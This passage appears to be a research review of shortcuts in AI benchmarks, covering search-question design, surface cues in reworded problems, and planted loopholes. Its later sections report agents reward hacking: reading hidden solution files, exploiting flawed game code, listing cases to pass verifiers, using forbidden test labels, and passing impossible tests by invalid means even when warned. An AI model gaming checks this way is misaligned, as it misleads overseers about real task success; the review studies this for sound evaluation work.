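The designer expects the agent to make four searches in sequence, finding the advisor, then the advisor's other students, then the plants they named, and finally the botanist. If the evidence for each clue is on a different page and each search returns one page, verifying all six clues takes at least six searches.

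But the last clue fits only one botanist. If a search for "botanist described 213 species of moss" returns her obituary, and the obituary gives that number, then P can contain only the last clue. M(P) and D(P) are both 1, so Q* = 1. The other five clues lengthen the question but don't make it harder for the ideal searcher.

If the designer changes "exactly 213" to "more than 200", that clue fits 30 botanists, and identifying the answer takes at least four clues. The shortest route then takes at least four searches, though the question still has six clues.

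By definition, adding a true clue to a question that already has a unique answer can't make the easiest route harder. Every set of clues that identified the answer before still does, and the new clue may provide an easier route. A real agent could still waste time on the extra clue, but a designer can't rely on that.

The easiest route also depends on the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* tests agents on BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of them when it searched with BM25, a keyword-matching formula. With an embedding model, it answered 70.1% and needed fewer searches.

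### Four ways to shorten the route

Deng and colleagues describe four kinds of shortcut, with examples from existing datasets. The botanist's 213 mosses are an overly selective clue, which creates a small identifying set. A real question asks for a year that meets four conditions, which involve a refugee convention, a UN agency, a grappling contest and the first regular color programs on American television. An agent searched only for the television programs, found June 1951, and used the other clues mainly to check that year.

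M(P) falls when one page covers several clues. Another question describes a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses started in Samoa by someone in the hospitality trade. The first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and mentioned its Samoan base, tourism business and assets across the Pacific.

Names, numbers and distinctive phrases in the question can lower D(P), because the agent doesn't have to discover them first. The quotation in the Jack Munro question worked this way, much as a function name in a bug report does.

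Prior knowledge doesn't lower either quantity, because the ideal searcher has none, but it can let a real agent finish in fewer searches than the ideal one. For example, one question led through a Roman conqueror and a naval battle to a legendary queen, and the agent suggested Cleopatra before its first search.

Removing one shortcut may achieve little if another remains, because the bound depends on the larger of M(P) and D(P) and on the easiest identifying set. In the botanist example, hiding the advisor's name keeps the intended chain at four searches, but this doesn't matter as long as the agent can search for 213 mosses.

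### How FORT builds its questions

FORT, Deng and colleagues' system for generating questions, is designed to block all four shortcuts. It starts from an obscure entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page, so that a model is less likely to be able to answer without searching. It then collects connected facts up to four links away, adding at most 20 entries.

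FORT takes its facts from different places, including ordinary websites, Google Scholar and Google Maps, so that a single page is less likely to cover several clues. It also combines facts into new ones that probably don't appear on any page, for example that two artists performed at the same venue. A language model then picks facts that reveal little individually. For Marie Curie, it would pick her job at a French university over her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

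When FORT writes the question, it leaves out the names of intermediate people and places and replaces exact values with vaguer descriptions. For example, 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century", and Harvard might become "an Ivy League university".

Next, a strong search agent tries to answer the draft. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, FORT revises the question once. One draft about a film mentioned an aviation incident from the year the film was released. It said the Soviet Union had shot down a target that came from somewhere with four runways, which was enough to identify the incident and therefore the year. The revision mentions only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport. In drafts with shortcuts, such revisions raised the average number of searches in successful attempts from 28.7 to 55.6.

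If the agent can't answer a draft question, FORT makes the clues more specific, because vague clues can fit more than one answer. When Deng and colleagues had people check a sample of these questions, 72% had a unique answer before revision and 90% did afterwards. Some of the remaining difficulty may therefore come from ambiguity rather than a need for search skill.

### What agents do with these questions

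Nobody can compute the easiest route to an answer on the open web, so Deng and colleagues measured what agents did. They counted searches, noted the round in which the correct answer first appeared in the search results or the agent's text, and checked whether the agent named the answer before any result contained it. The table shows averages for successful attempts by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on 200 questions from each of seven training datasets.

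| Dataset | Round when answer first appeared | Searches | Answer named before it was found | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
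| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |

DeepResearch-9K had the lowest success rate, but when the agent succeeded, the answer appeared earlier than in any other dataset. So a question that agents often get wrong can still have a short route. FORT and REDSearcher had similar success rates, but the answer appeared two and a half times later in FORT. The overall pattern was the same with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. However, the agent named the answer early more often in FORT than in the three easiest datasets, so FORT did not do best on every measure.

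The comparison somewhat favors FORT because the system had used the same kinds of measurements to revise its questions. A late answer also doesn't prove that no short route existed, because the agent may have missed one.

Deng and colleagues then removed FORT's protections one after another and tested the resulting versions on 3,000 questions. With the protections gone, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, the number of searches fell from 92.3 to 30.7, and the answer appeared in round 4.5 instead of 16.1. The protections make agents search more, but not only by blocking shortcuts. Blurring a date, for example, also makes the clue harder to use in the intended way.

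### Whether the training gains come from removing shortcuts

FORT is mainly for training search agents. Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 answer the questions, then trained three smaller Qwen models, which they call FORT-Searcher, to imitate 40,000 of its successful attempts. The table compares the trained models with the original Qwen models and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, and WideSearch tests whether agents can collect many facts into a table.

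| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (teacher) | 84.4 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.9 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 62.3 |
| FORT-Searcher-35B-A3B | 83.3 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4 | 55.4 | 78.9 | 58.4 |
| FORT-Searcher-9B | 75.2 | 75.6 | 82.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.2 | 40.3 | 78.0 | 53.3 |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | 74.4 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 57.9 |

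The largest FORT-Searcher almost matches its teacher on BrowseComp. Much of its 20-point gain there could come from imitating a very good searcher, regardless of which questions it was trained on. On the two BrowseComp benchmarks, agents could restart up to five times if they ran out of turns. Without restarts, training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on the model.

FORT-Searcher also beats other agents built on the same base models. The largest difference is with REDSearcher, which scored 57.4 on BrowseComp, while a version of FORT-Searcher with the same base model scored 77.2. But this comparison doesn't control for the teacher or the amount of training data.

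In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues made four training sets of 3,000 attempts each, all by the same teacher model, and trained a copy of one model on each set. Three sets used questions from the six older datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 searches per attempt. The agents trained on these sets scored 55.7, 59.7 and 60.7 on BrowseComp, respectively. The fourth set used FORT questions and also averaged 100 searches per attempt, and the agent trained on it scored 63.9.

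Longer searches therefore added 5.0 points, and switching to FORT questions added another 3.2. Neither the teacher nor the average number of searches can explain the 3.2 points, but removing shortcuts is only one possible explanation. FORT questions also differ from the older ones in their topics, sources and wording, and may resemble BrowseComp more closely. Each score comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance. But the benefit might be larger with 40,000 attempts than with 3,000.

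Training on FORT questions with fewer protections also lowered BrowseComp scores, from 61.9 to 58.1 and then 54.9. But removing protections shortens the searches too, so the drop doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. And higher scores don't show that the trained agents rely less on shortcuts, because BrowseComp questions may also contain shortcuts.

### Finding the evidence in a company's files

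Judging a question's difficulty by its easiest route leaves out the effort of finding that route. An agent may need only two documents but have to look through hundreds to find them. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much easier a task becomes when someone has already picked out the relevant files.

Researchers reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records, with identifying details removed. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the firm, such as assessing a product's shelf life and auditing a change of supplier. The tasks have 72 pass-or-fail criteria in total. In one condition, the agent could see everything the employee doing the task would see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other, it saw only the files one of the experts had selected for the task, typically about nine. The instructions and grading were the same in both conditions.

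Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 192 runs, half in each condition. All three are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

| Measure | All files the employee could see | Files selected for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Required evidence read | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

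The agents did better with the selected files because they found the evidence more often. Once they had read it, they passed about equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian estimate that if the agents had found the evidence among all the files as often as among the selected ones, they would have passed 78.4% of the criteria, slightly more than they passed with the selected files. The estimate assumes that agents would have used the evidence they missed as well as the evidence they found, which may not be true if they tended to miss the more difficult documents.

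The selection of files is a surface cue because a file's presence suggests that it matters. The agent still has to work out how to do the task, but a real employee would also have to find the right files. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all from one company. The 95% interval for the difference in criteria passed runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points.

One task showed the opposite result. When agents had to defend the validation of a process, the share of criteria they passed was 13.0 points lower with the selected files, although they read the required evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that would have helped the agents understand that evidence.

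Selecting the files also brought the models' scores closer together. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when they had to search all the files, but by 7.7 points when they were given the selected ones. Much of its lead apparently came from being better at finding evidence, which a benchmark with preselected files would barely measure.

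## Easy and hard versions of one computing problem, reworded

Adding clues to a search question changes both its wording and its difficulty, so it is hard to tell which an agent responds to. Some pairs of computer science problems can be worded almost identically even though one is far harder than the other.

Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that no two friends are together. A program can do this quickly and without guessing. It puts one student in group A, that student's friends in group B, their friends in group A, and so on. It then repeats the process for any students with no link to the first one. If this ever puts two friends in the same group, no valid split exists.

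With three groups, the friends of a student in group A can go in B or C. A wrong choice may not cause a conflict until many students later, and the program then has to go back and try another. Computer scientists call the two-group and three-group problems 2-coloring and 3-coloring, because they picture the students as points in a network and the groups as colors. The best 3-coloring method in *Faster Exact Algorithms for 3- and 4-Coloring* (Yamano and Shibuya, 2026) takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 1.3159ⁿ, where n is the number of points. That is about 16 for 10 points and 800 billion for 100.

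2-coloring belongs to P, the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². 3-coloring is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds a solution in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them.

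Pairs like this let researchers vary difficulty and wording separately. They can change either the number of groups or the story about students while holding the other fixed. If models can't use surface cues as shortcuts on hard tasks, changing the story should lower a model's performance less with three groups than with two.

A problem's class describes how the work grows with problem size in the worst case, so a hard problem can still have easy examples. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in which every condition on a list must be satisfied and each involves three yes-or-no choices. One version reworded the problem as ordering food that suits everybody. Random examples are hardest at about 4.3 conditions per choice, because with fewer a solution nearly always exists and with many more it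 almost never does. The wording stayed the same throughout, but the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models fell to about 10% on the hardest examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did better on the hardest examples than those four did on the easy ones.

### One task in two wordings

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) presents a small coloring task in two versions. The textbook version asks for the fewest colors needed to color four nodes so that no two connected nodes match, where the connections are between nodes 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. In the other version, a teacher wants to split four students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together, and the same numbered pairs are friends. The solution to both is to put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The second version gives the same facts without the words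 "node" and "color", which point to a famous problem.

The researchers wrote three such stories for each of three hard problems and kept the prompts similar in length. When GPT-4o had to write a program that called an optimization solver, its success rate on coloring fell from 56.0% with the textbook wording to an average of 12.2% with the stories. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on the same task rose from 91.3% to 97.1%. When R1 had to work out the answers without a program, the stories lowered its score by 2.9 points on coloring, 0.3 on packing a knapsack and 12.0 on finding the shortest round trip.

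### How P2NPCBench rewrites its problems

All three of those problems are hard, so they can't show whether wording matters more on easy ones. P2NPCBench, a benchmark from October 2026, varies both difficulty and wording. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues built it in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) from 12 families of problems, each with an easy version in P and a hard, NP-complete version. In one family, the task is to connect sites in a network as cheaply as possible. This is easy if every site needs a connection and hard if only some do, because the program then has to choose which of the other sites to route connections through.

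Models write one Python program for each problem statement. They can't run it, see an error message or try again, so they are not acting as agents, and the results apply to agents only by analogy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the statements in up to ten rounds to make them harder. In each round, a panel of four other models tries to solve the current version. GPT-5.6 Luna then looks for a shortcut that the successful models share, and Gemini rewrites the statement to remove it. The process ends early once every panel model has failed at least once. The rewritten statements have titles such as "Workbench Layout" and "Culinary Event Sequencing", and they must not name an algorithm or a complexity class.

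Several checks are meant to keep the answer unchanged. A reference program that solves the original must produce the stated answer to every example in the new version. Automatic scans confirm that the input format and numerical limits are the same, and a model outside the panel must solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna must also give the rewrite full marks for keeping the original question. Three students then compared 480 rewritten statements with the originals, and the researchers removed the 20 that the students judged unfaithful. About 4% of the statements that nobody checked by hand may have the same fault.

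### What rewording cost

Sayeedi and colleagues evaluated 12 models that were not on the panel, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The table gives the average share of statements solved. A statement counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

| Statements | Easy class | Hard class | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,114, from every round | 63.8% | 35.4% | 28.4 |
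| Before rewriting | 86.0% | 61.4% | 24.6 |
| After the last round | 56.4% | 41.9% | 14.5 |

The hard-class average over all rounds, 35.4%, should lie between the scores before and after rewriting, but it is below both. The researchers may have averaged the results differently, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The gap between the classes also doesn't reflect difficulty alone, because only the hard-class prompts strictly warned about time limits and asked for the fastest possible program.

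Rewording lowered scores by 29.6 points on the easy class and 19.5 on the hard class, so wording still mattered a great deal on the harder problems. The smaller drop on the hard class does not by itself show that hard tasks leave less room for cues, because the models also had fewer successes to lose there. They lost 34% of their original successes on the easy class and 32% on the hard class. The smaller drop is only partly a floor effect, since the hard-class averages are well above zero, although Gemma-3-4B solved just 7.3% of hard-class statements.

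Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that the gap between the classes narrowed because familiarity with textbook wording had caused part of it. However, the gap would also narrow if both scores fell by the same proportion. If both had fallen by a third, the gap would have shrunk from 24.6 points to 16.4, close to the 14.5 they found.

Losses also varied widely around these averages from family to family. Coloring reversed the overall pattern, with a loss of 30.6 points on 3-coloring and 15.8 on 2-coloring. In the family that includes 3-SAT, the hard version lost only 8.7 points, while the easy version lost 48.6 and ended up with the lower score. The easy statements also went through more rounds of rewriting, 6.6 on average compared with 5.0 for the hard ones.

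### How much of the loss comes from missing cues

Some of the edits add false cues instead of removing real ones. Gemini could choose from eleven strategies, including one that makes a hard problem look easy to solve and another that makes an easy problem seem to need advanced methods. A model misled by these cues is sensitive to wording, but it may not have relied on the textbook wording of the original problems. Other strategies add true but irrelevant constraints or state the limits indirectly, so the model has more to read and work out. The problem statements average 378 words, much longer than those in typical programming contests.

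The rewriting also continued until the panel failed, which favors versions that happen to confuse models. Even harmless rewording can change scores substantially. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 the same tasks in nine styles, such as a checklist or a lesson for a student. On one olympiad problem, its average score ranged from 57.7 to 79.4 out of 100 across styles. Choosing the worst of several ordinary rewordings could therefore produce a sizable drop by itself. But the effect was statistically significant on only two of their five tasks, and they tried just one prompt per style.

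On the hard class of P2NPCBench, crashes caused an estimated 44.1% of failed tests. Nearly half of those crashes, or about a fifth of all failed tests, came from code with syntax or indentation errors, often because the code was cut off or had explanatory text mixed in. Rewording could have contributed by making the models reason for longer and run out of space, but Sayeedi and colleagues don't report how often this happened with the original wording.

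Another 27.1% of the crashes came from misreading the input. On the site-connection problem, Gemma-3-27B wrote a program that expected three numbers on the first line instead of four. The rewritten statement had introduced the fourth, a limit on the total cost, in ordinary prose. The rewording probably caused this mistake, but the missing information was about the input format, not which algorithm to use. An agent that could run its program on the example would have seen the error and might have fixed it.

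Sayeedi and colleagues also argue that slow programs explain few of the failures, because raising the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds increased the hard-class score only from 28.5% to 31.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program whose running time doubles with each added item can handle only three more items in ten times the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose a correct method that needed a table with 2¹²⁰ entries per site, and the program crashed before reaching the time limit. Timeouts caused 22.7% of failed tests on the hard class, which is better evidence for the claim.

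The loss of about a third of the original successes is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much missing cues reduce these models' success. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a much smaller effect. Across the three problems, changing the story lowered its score by an average of about 5 points when it worked without a program and did not lower it when it wrote one. But the stories only thinly disguised the problems, and R1 named the underlying problem about 70% of the time, so these results may understate the effect of a better disguise.

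One way to measure how much removing the cue lowers performance would be to restore it. Duchnowski and colleagues did this by telling the other models which textbook problem the task resembled. In most conditions the stories remained harder than the textbook versions, so the missing name does not explain most of the loss for those older models. Sayeedi and colleagues did not try this, but adding the problem's name to their final statements, with nothing else changed, would show how much of the loss it can recover. Until then, it is reasonable to say that textbook wording helps on both classes, but not that it accounts for a third of the successes.

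### Familiar solutions to changed problems

A model's reliance on familiarity is easier to see when the wording stays recognizable and the problem changes. *ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) alters programming-contest problems so that the original solution no longer works, for example by allowing much larger inputs or by letting the data change while the program runs. Success rates fell from 92.3% to 55.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 86.5% to 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of this drop occurred because the new problems are harder, often requiring a more advanced algorithm. But of 400 failed programs by the older GPT-4o that the researchers classified, 42.3% had reused the old solution and only 9.0% had failed because of ordinary bugs.

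Failing programs also reused the old solution more often as the inputs grew. Some of this increase is automatic, because the old solution is fast enough to pass on small inputs, where reusing it doesn't count as a failure. Only the rest of the increase might suggest that harder problems push models back to familiar methods.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar trend in how a model reasons about problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. With the original wording, the model wrote code in its reasoning for 27.7% of the easiest problems and nearly half of the medium-difficulty ones. The researchers interpret this as falling back on memorized contest patterns when a problem is hard. When they reformulated the problems to look less like contest tasks, the rate stayed below 1% at every difficulty level. The increase alone doesn't prove that the model was recalling solutions,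 because writing code can also be a sensible way to work through a harder problem. But the drop after reformulation shows that the contest format was prompting the model to write code, and it did so more often on harder problems.

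## Planted shortcuts in games and data tasks of rising difficulty

If harder problems push models back to familiar methods, they may also push agents toward invalid ones. To test this, researchers plant a shortcut in a task, giving the agent an invalid route to a high score, and then make the valid route harder in steps. The shortcut rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes the shortcut.

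Most planted shortcuts are loopholes, such as an answer file apparently left behind by accident, rather than surface cues. An agent can follow a cue without noticing it, and doing so is often legitimate, as when it searches for a function named in a bug report. It usually has to find a loophole and then decide to use it, and it may have been trained not to. The rate at which agents use loopholes therefore can't show how often they follow cues, but it can show whether they switch to an easier route when the honest one gets harder and the easier one stays the same. The two rival hypotheses about difficulty disagree on whether agents do this.

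### Puzzles with a way around them

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds loopholes to a collection of text games to create Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The agent plays through tools and can also browse a small simulated file system. For the difficulty experiment, the researchers hid a file with the solution and left a flaw in the game's code that makes winning easier. The software records whether the agent reads the file or uses the flaw, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behavior. The prompt mentioned the file system without forbidding the agent to open other files, so some agents may have thought this was allowed.

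The experiment used three games. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order.

| Game | What makes it harder | Five levels, easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Fewer guesses | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | More disks | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
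| 15-puzzle | More random moves to shuffle the tiles | 5, 15, 25, 35, 50 |

Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus) played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 runs. The shortcut rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, but not for all. With only ten runs behind each rate, chance could explain the exceptions and some of the smaller rises. A model that takes the shortcut half the time could easily do so in three runs at one level and seven at the next.

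Some of the rise in Tower of Hanoi may also come from honest mistakes. The puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so a weak model has far more chances to make an illegal move that the flawed code accepts. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable model may trigger a flaw by accident.

The researchers also made the loophole harder to use in Wordle, over six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the solution file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many folders. The shortcut rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time when the prompt gave its location, and never otherwise. Whether a model takes the shortcut evidently depends on how hard both the shortcut and the intended route are, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' argument that neural networks learn whichever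 solution is easiest for them.

### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and identifies which trains go east. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The models reply only once, so they are not acting as agents.

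The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains without finding any rule. Helff and colleagues detect this by also checking the reply against a copy of the puzzle that renames the trains and cars but keeps their properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train there has that name. A reply counts as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check and fails on the renamed copy.

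The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of 250. The 16 models and settings tested produced 2 shortcuts in the basic tier, 39 in the easy, 190 in the medium and 269 in the hard. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced 368 of these 500. Eleven of the 16 produced none, including GPT-4o and all the others trained without rewards for automatically checked answers.

These totals exaggerate the effect of difficulty on the models' choices. A model can take a shortcut only on a puzzle it fails to solve properly, and it fails more of the hard ones. The table therefore gives shortcuts as a share of each model's unsolved puzzles. The counts of unsolved puzzles are approximate because they come from rounded accuracy figures.

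| Model | Easy tier | Medium tier | Hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 of 65 (57%) | 147 of 220 (67%) | 184 of 243 (76%) |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 of 1 | 23 of 65 (35%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 of 5 | 14 of 125 (11%) | 18 of 193 (9%) |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 of 38 | 0 of 185 | 0 of 230 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 0 | 3 of 58 (5%) | 1 of 125 (1%) |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 3 of 223 (1%) | 7 of 245 (3%) |

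GPT-5 Nano took five times as many shortcuts on the hard tier as on the easy one, and left nearly four times as many puzzles unsolved. Most of the increase in shortcuts therefore came from failing more often, and the rest from taking the shortcut more often after failing. For GPT-5 Mini at medium effort, only the number of failures rose.

GPT-5 Mini at low effort left 230 of the 250 hard puzzles unsolved but never listed cases, so failure alone doesn't lead to shortcuts. With more reasoning, it solved more puzzles and took more shortcuts, so it may need time to think of them. But long reasoning isn't enough either, since GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as GPT-5 Mini did at medium effort and took only four shortcuts in all. These models date from 2025, and the results don't include any of the leading models of 2026.

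### Data tasks with an optional shortcut

The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a set of three data tasks, are closer to surface cues because they are patterns in the data. Agents receive a table of training examples and must write a program that predicts a value for each row of a public test table. They can revise the program and check its public score as often as time allows. The researchers then run the program on hidden data that lacks the planted pattern. If it does much worse there, its public score was misleading.

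In the entity-overlap task, each row has an ID for its source, such as a user or device. The value to predict depends partly on 50 measured features and partly on an offset specific to the source. An honest program learns the effect of the features. A program that looks up the average for each ID also captures the offset, but those offsets don't help with the new sources in the hidden data. In the near-duplicate task, each public test row nearly matches some training rows and has exactly the same value, so a program can copy the answer. In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest program can get more than 50% right on average.

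Seven agents completed 1,258 runs, and two language models judged whether each submitted program relied on a shortcut. On average, they flagged 57.1% of the runs. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in over half of its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The shortcut rate fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the real signal easier to fit. The way they generated the data supports this. In the two tasks with a signal, the 80 training rows of the smallest dataset come from only 20 distinct sources or originals, too few to estimate the effects of 50 features. The 10,000-row dataset has 2,000 distinct sources or originals, which is plenty. Most of the fall in the shortcut rate came between these two sizes.

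The rate did not fall in the entity-overlap task, however. Prasad and colleagues think the agents kept using the IDs because this was still the easiest way to get a high score. The ID column is also easy to see in a table of any size, whereas an agent has to compare rows to notice near-copies.

The judging rule may explain some of the fall. The judges could count a run as a shortcut if its program did much better on the public data than on the hidden data, even if the code contained no obvious trick. A 100-row dataset has only 20 public test rows, so an agent that tried ten unrelated programs on the coin-flip task and kept the best would typically score about 67% by luck. With 20,000 test rows, luck would add only about half a percentage point. The same behavior can therefore count as a shortcut on a small dataset but not on a large one.

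The no-signal task had the lowest shortcut rate, at 16.3%, compared with 82.5% for entity overlap and 72.5% for near-duplicates. Honest work can't succeed on the no-signal task, so its rate should have been the highest if agents simply took more shortcuts as honest work got harder. The exact figure is uncertain because one judge flagged 11.7% of these runs and the other 21.0%. The judges also excused agents that had looked at the test labels if the submitted program didn't use them. But even 21.0% is far below the other two rates. The rate is likely low because the task offers no handy pattern like an ID. The surest way to a high score was to use the test labels, which the instructions expressly prohibited.

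Agents behave very differently on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so an honest solution can't pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four recent models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and all four passed by invalid means in 78% to 100% of the tasks. When no honest solution can pass, the shortcut rate can therefore be very high or low, depending on what else the task offers.

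In half of the BaitBench runs, the prompt also told agents not to rely on leaked or duplicated data or similar shortcuts. This lowered the shortcut rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. Some agents mainly changed how they described their work. In pairs of matching runs where the agent took the shortcut both times, the share that openly questioned its validity rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it.

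### Why the rate rises

Several things could explain why agents take more shortcuts on harder tasks. Agents may look for another approach when the intended one fails or seems likely to fail. Harder tasks may also take longer, which gives agents more chances to find a loophole. Or judges may classify runs on harder tasks differently.

Judging can't explain the rise in TextArena or the train puzzles, because software detects the shortcuts there by fixed rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also detects shortcuts this way, and compares standard and hard versions of multi-step tasks such as processing data and searching logs. The hard versions have more data, stricter limits and more checks, but the same loopholes. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models tested, for example from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%,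 a rise small enough to be chance.

Longer solutions could explain much of this increase. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard versions and 23 in the hard ones. If every call carried the same small chance of a shortcut, the shortcut rate would nearly double. For the seven models with the highest rates, the rate rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, about what length alone would produce. The rate rose more steeply for the other models, but they started below 1%, where a handful of runs can change the factor substantially.

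In another of Thaman's experiments, agents had to complete several steps in a row. The shortcut rate jumped when the chain included a fifth step, then leveled off or fell slightly with a sixth and seventh, which suggests that the number of steps alone doesn't explain the rate. The fifth step is the first whose result agents can't check themselves, because the grader uses hidden data. Agents may take more shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work will succeed.

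The timing of shortcuts is also evidence against the idea that agents take more of them simply because runs are longer. For Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, Roth and colleagues left a folder with the solution and tests in each of 89 programming and system tasks. When the prompt warned agents not to exploit any vulnerability, four of the five models still opened these files in 11.8% to 25.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 59.8%. The average rate was higher on tasks that take models longer to solve honestly, but half of the first uses came in the first quarter of a run. If agents had merely stumbled on the folder during long runs, more of the first uses should have come late.

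These early shortcuts also suggest that agents don't always wait until they have failed. In TextArena, one model with only two Wordle guesses read the game's code before making either, so it may have expected to lose. But Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that recent coding models usually start looking for the answer once they stop making progress honestly, most often on the hardest tasks.

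Wordle helps separate length from difficulty, since its harder versions allow fewer guesses. But browsing files doesn't use up guesses, so a harder game is not necessarily a shorter run. There is also some evidence that extra chances to find a shortcut matter. When three models played ten Wordle games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, they often needed several games to find the solution file, but nearly always used it again after that.

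No experiment here separates the effect of failing from the effect of expecting to fail. A test could tell agents that an easy puzzle is very hard and check whether they look for a loophole before trying to solve it.

A harder task can also lower the shortcut rate if the shortcut itself takes skill. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on coding problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. A model could decline to submit, and a run counted as a shortcut only if the program passed every test, including the faulty one. The version with easy problems had one of the highest average shortcut rates of the eight settings in the study. A model normally has to solve the problem to pass all the other tests, so on hard problems it may fail those tests even if it would cheat on the faulty one.

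Difficulty also depends on the model, so a benchmark can stop revealing shortcuts as models improve. *EvilGenie* (2025), which measures shortcuts on programming problems, found that models that solved more problems generally took fewer shortcuts. *EvilGenie* does not rule out that stronger models take just as many, but on harder tasks. Thaman's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fit this possibility, since neither took any shortcuts on the standard tasks but both took a few on the hard ones.

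## Features that are hard for people or for models to learn

A benchmark designer who wants to discourage shortcuts can make a task harder by making the intended feature harder to learn or by making the cue harder to pick up. These two changes can have opposite effects.

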